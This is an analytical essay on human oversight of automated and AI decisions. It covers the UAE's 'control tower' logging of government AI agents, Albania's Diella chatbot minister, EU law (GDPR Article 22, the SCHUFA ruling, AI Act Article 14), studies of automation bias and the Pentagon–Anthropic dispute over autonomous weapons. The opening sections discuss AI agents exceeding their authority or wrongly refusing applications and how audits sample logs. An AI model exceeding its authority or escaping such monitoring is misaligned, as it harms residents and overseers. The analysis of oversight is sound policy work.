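Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI, described the safeguards at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai. Every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and people and AI systems continuously audit the logs. Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored* reports that the audits are meant to stop agents from exceeding their authority.

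A complete log would help an investigator find the step that went wrong, but somebody has to read it. At Anthropic, people saw only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that software had flagged, and a government that automates half its work will produce a very large number of logs. An audit that looks for agents exceeding their authority could also miss an agent that wrongly refuses an application, because that agent may have acted within its authority.

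Al Olama also said that the government had mapped all its services and ruled out around 30% as too risky for AI agents. This exclusion is probably the most useful safeguard, because it does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake later. But if 70% of services are eligible and the target is 50%, ministries have to convert five of every seven eligible services. A ministry that falls behind will be tempted to reclassify a risky service as safe enough.

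He gave the mapping as the reason for choosing 50%. But the government's September review lists the assessment of services in the first phase of implementation, which came after the April announcement. There may have been an earlier, rougher survey. If not, the figure came before the assessment, and ministries assessed the risks knowing that the prime minister needed the results to support it.

Al Olama's most important restriction is on decisions that affect people's livelihoods, which he called "a red line" for agents. Yet he named some document renewals as lower-risk work in which agents could have more freedom, and these can affect livelihoods too. Roughly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, and most of them need a valid permit to live and work there. Work permits and residency are among the first services planned for Mira. The government could still keep to the restriction if Mira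 only submitted applications, or if software could approve a permit but only a person could refuse one, which is how Sweden handles parental benefit. In his reported remarks, Al Olama did not say which of these the government intends.

### What a resident can do about a wrong decision

Al Olama says that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. This sensible rule should prevent an agency from blaming its software. A resident can complain to that institution, and UAE courts can cancel unlawful administrative decisions. Under tax law, people can also ask the tax authority to review a decision and appeal to a disputes committee.

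To use these routes, she has to know that the decision was wrong and why. In August, the government issued a design guide that tells agencies to explain the steps of a transaction, obtain consent before acting and let customers track requests. The principles that WAM lists do not include a duty to give reasons for a refusal or a right to have a person reconsider it. A foreign worker whose permit has lapsed may also have to leave the country before a court hears his case.

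Little independent evidence about the plan exists. The figures for converted services and satisfied customers come from the government, and most reports appear in state media or in newspapers with close ties to the ruling families. None of these figures measures how often an agent is wrong. The UAE Accountability Authority, which audits federal bodies, could recheck a random sample of decisions and publish the error rate. The government could also publish how many decisions people challenge and how many it then reverses, though a low number of challenges might only mean that residents are afraid to complain.

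### "A vendor's metric"

Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, Slovenia's former minister for digital transformation, called the plan reckless in the month it came out. They object that an agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, that nobody can reconstruct a long series of automated steps, and that citizens end up having to prove their innocence. They also dismiss speed of adoption as "a vendor's metric", which is fair, since software companies have good reason to count installations.

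Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's examples include Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They also cite Arkansas and Idaho, which used algorithms instead of nurses to decide how much home care disabled people needed, although such decisions require professional judgment. They report that people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia lost 20–50% of their care until courts stopped the systems.

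The examples do not show that the UAE's current services are dangerous. Governments used those systems to find fraud or ration money, whereas an agent in Ajman renews trade licences, and its mistakes should be easier to spot and correct. The control tower also partly resolves the objection about lost steps, if the logs are complete. Al Olama's position does little to resolve the burden of proof, because making an institution responsible does not settle who has to show that it was wrong.

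In each of these countries, people outside the government helped to end the harm: judges in Arkansas and Idaho, two women with legal aid lawyers in Australia, and journalists and members of parliament in the Netherlands. The UAE has courts but no political parties, and its laws punish much criticism of the state. An error that a minister wanted to keep quiet could therefore last longer there.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh expect other governments to feel pressure to follow. Al Olama thinks it is too late to argue about slowing AI down: "that train has left the station". But nobody is forcing the UAE to hurry. Residents cannot renew their Emirati residence permits in another country, so the government would lose few users by testing its agents for another year. It is competing for investors and prestige, and Sheikh Mohammed has said that the country "will settle for nothing less than first place".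 Unlike stock exchanges, which had no choice about competing, governments can choose whether to enter that race.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, instead justified handing decisions to a machine by saying that people could not trust officials. In September 2025 he appointed Diella, a chatbot depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as a minister. He promised that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. He has called Albania "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody. The European Union wants the country to fight corruption before it can join.

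El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Rama also said he was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. The two statements contradict each other, and so far neither describes what Diella does. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network looked into its work in September 2026 and could not establish what part it played in tenders. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the head of the procurement agency told the network the project was "still in development", and that staff had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

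Diella still does the job it had before its promotion, helping people use e-Albania, the government's website. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* credits it with about 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. Procurement was still a future task in November, and the economy minister hopes to introduce AI there by "autumn of next year", according to a government page, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. More than a year after Diella's appointment, there is no good evidence that it has decided a single tender. It seems to hold its post in name only, the position critics of delegation fear people will end up in.

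Even if Diella worked as intended, officials could still favour their friends and relatives. If they write a road tender that requires bidders to own an asphalt plant within 30 kilometres, and only one company does, the software will choose that company. Discretion would also move to the people who build and maintain the software, as it did in the Dutch grants office. In Albania those people work for the national information agency, AKSHI. Prosecutors placed its director and her deputy under house arrest over allegations that the agency had rigged tenders for a criminal group. There is no sign that anyone misused Diella itself, but a government that distrusts its officials gains little from replacing them with software that some of them build.

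Rama's government never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and EU law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

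## Laws that require a human decision

The right to human intervention in EU law comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The idea dates from 1978, when France barred its courts from judging a person's conduct on the basis of an automated profile. In 1995 an EU directive extended similar protection to matters such as credit and work. The formal rights in these laws do not necessarily give people effective control.

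### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention.

Companies and governments may still make such automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. A law that authorises automated decisions must also include safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

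Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes as processing "without human intervention". A bank could therefore try to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer click to accept whatever the software recommended.

### The SCHUFA ruling

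A German case tested how much that click matters legally. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

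The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, OQ would get no proper explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her how it had calculated the score, and the bank would have to explain a calculation it didn't know.

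The CJEU also read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, so a company can violate it even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions, and the German court doubted that German law provided one.

The ruling recognises that a credit agency can effectively control a decision that is formally the bank's. But it does not specify how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the rule to apply. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers, the rule clearly applies. If it refuses 70, lawyers could argue either way. A bank might also approve a few low scorers each month to stay outside the rule. The rule probably would not have covered Kentucky's judges, who often ignored their risk score's recommendation.

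The CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how her data had led to the result, and that a judge or regulator must weigh any trade secrets against that right.

### What an overseer must be able to do

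Article 22 mostly helps people after a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight while a system is in use. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including many that assess people for loans, jobs or public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things an overseer must be able to do. The table applies them to the loan officer.

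| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean at a bank |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | She knows that the software has seen few self-employed applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She has studied wrong recommendations that colleagues approved |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of repayment |
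| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can lend to someone the software rejected |
| Interrupt the system | She can stop it if it starts refusing everyone from one town |

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police and border guards.

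The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not explicitly mention time. A loan officer with 24 seconds per application could have a certificate, full authority and a stop button, and still not have time to read the files.

Legislators intended human oversight to catch risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity.

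Proving that a human overseer failed because of automation bias will be hard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a court would first have to know what the right decision was. In hiring, the developer and the employer may define fairness differently, and the overseer may not know whose definition to apply. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias.

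### Green's case against human oversight

Both laws rest on the assumption that a person who can intervene will improve decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares that assumption with research on how people use software. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

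Green argues that an institution can get around the first kind of policy by adding a person who approves every decision. A right to human review after a decision helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then the decision may already have harmed them.

Letting people overrule software does not reliably help, because they are bad at telling when it is wrong. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule the risk scores they are given in order to detain people, as judges in Kentucky did.

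The policies that require "meaningful" human involvement do not define it, but they generally expect an overseer to understand the algorithm, consider other evidence and have the power to disagree. Green cites experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's recommendations made people trust the wrong ones more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

He also argues that oversight policies make bad software look safe. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then the court needs to know whether those changes are improvements.

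Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it, then obtain approval through a democratic review. The review could be slow, and officials might mislead the reviewers, as they misled cabinet about Robodebt. But if Robodebt's officials had been required to publish their plan for income averaging in 2015, lawyers could have challenged it before the first letters went out.

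His evidence that people override software badly is strong for questions that have an agreed right answer, such as whether two photographs show the same man. It is weaker when officials pursue aims the software wasn't designed to serve, as the Virginia judges did when they were lenient with young offenders.

### Testing 1,411 overseers

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender.

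The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" kind ignored both.

The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each chose between two applicants 12 times and could earn more by picking people who had done more sums or repaid more money. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from the fair AI and 477 saw those from the generic AI. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

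The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

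This is a problem for Article 14, which singles out automation bias as the danger. A fairly weak influence reversed the preference for women because it pushed everyone in the same direction. An employer who counted overrides would have found many and might have concluded that oversight was working.

Participants earned only about €4 to €6 on average, and nobody could sue them for discrimination, so a real employer has more reason to be careful. But in follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a real job might also make them less willing to object. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous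 monitoring of the results.

### Blame without power

An overseer who cannot prevent a mistake may still take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the overseer protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

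In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports that the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for her to react. Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

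Vasquez was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. As in the automated plants Bainbridge described, it was predictable that somebody with so little to do would stop paying attention.

A loan officer who follows her software's advice can blame the software, but Vasquez could not. The difference may lie in who has the power to shift blame. A Kentucky judge could cite the legislature, whereas Vasquez, a safety driver, was up against a large company. In Detroit, after police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, both the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the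 time. A law that names an overseer without giving her time or authority could make it easier to blame her for the system's mistakes.

### Can time, training and authority help?

Many of the overseers in these studies had little time, little information about the case, or no way to learn from their mistakes. People with better working conditions have performed better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They could compare the score with details from the caller and the family's records.

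Green also cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. A bank could require this immediately, but it would lose some of the time it bought the software to save. An officer who spent five minutes on each of her 300 daily decisions would need 25 hours a day instead of two.

The evidence for training is more modest. In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview after seeing recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing reduced participants' bias by 13%.

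The Berlin research institute HIIG argues from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous lending cases. This is plausible, but few studies have directly compared people, software and the two together. In a 2026 paper, Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers describe such comparisons of fairness in hiring as scarce.

Some arithmetic shows when an imperfect overseer is worth having. Suppose software gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The overseer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she improves the results when

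*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*).

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the software's errors. If the software is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, she corrects 30 decisions, so to do more good than harm she must spoil fewer than 30 of the other 950, or about 3%. If the software is wrong in only 1% of cases, she corrects six and can spoil no more than five of the other 990. The better the software gets, the more selective she has to be about overriding it, which is a large part of why Green doubts that people can do this job.

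Human review is much more likely to help when people ask for it. If 30% of those who complain received a wrong decision, the same overseer would correct 180 of 1,000 cases and could wrongly change up to 25% of the correct decisions before doing more harm than good. The review that Article 22 offers may therefore work better than checking every file. But it does nothing for people who don't complain, and the bank would have to look for wrong decisions among their cases by rechecking a random sample.

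Regulators could measure *c* and *f* instead of assuming they are good enough. The Parliament Magazine's article called for mandatory tests of human oversight while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. A bank could add files with known errors to its officers' normal work and count how many they catch, much as airlines test pilots in simulators. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but does not prescribe such a test.

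### Governments loosen and tighten the rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records that it has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The change, made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, allows companies to let software make significant decisions in many more situations, as long as they inform people, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

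The British law is stricter than the wording it replaced in one respect. It treats a decision as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement, so an officer's click is not enough to make it a human decision. But the law also drops the general ban on solely automated decisions and leaves it more to people to notice a bad decision and object. The government wanted economic growth and predicted that the whole Act would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. Lenders and insurers gain more freedom to automate. Digital rights groups such as the Open Rights Group opposed the change.

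The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Banks and employers do not have to comply with Article 14 until the December 2027 date.

The European Commission argued that companies could not prepare because the technical standards were late. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI company Mistral, had already asked for a two-year pause. Civil rights groups objected that people would go without protection during the delay.

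In November 2025 the Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it much easier for a bank to justify deciding on loans by software alone. The proposal is in a separate bill from the AI Act's postponement, and Eduverse lists the original Article 22 as still in force in the EU.

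California moved the other way in September 2026, when it banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. Trade unions had backed that bill to protect workers from being fired by software, while business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it as costly and too broad. The new ban has the weakness Green found in other rules against "solely" automated decisions, because it will protect workers only if the manager who signs the dismissal has examined the case.

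Laws that require a human decision bind all the firms in a market, which eases the competitive pressure to automate. But governments compete too, and both the UK and the EU presented looser rules as a way to help their economies. Human decisions may be easier to protect for dismissals than for loans, because an employer makes far fewer dismissals than a bank makes credit decisions, so human review costs less, and because workers have unions to lobby for it. Australia has promised a framework for automated government decisions since Robodebt but has not yet passed one.

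### Weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. A US Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful technology. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the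 company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the decision in court, while OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The government reasonably objected to letting a private company set military policy, but because no law required human control, the restriction on autonomous weapons depended on a contract that the Pentagon could replace.
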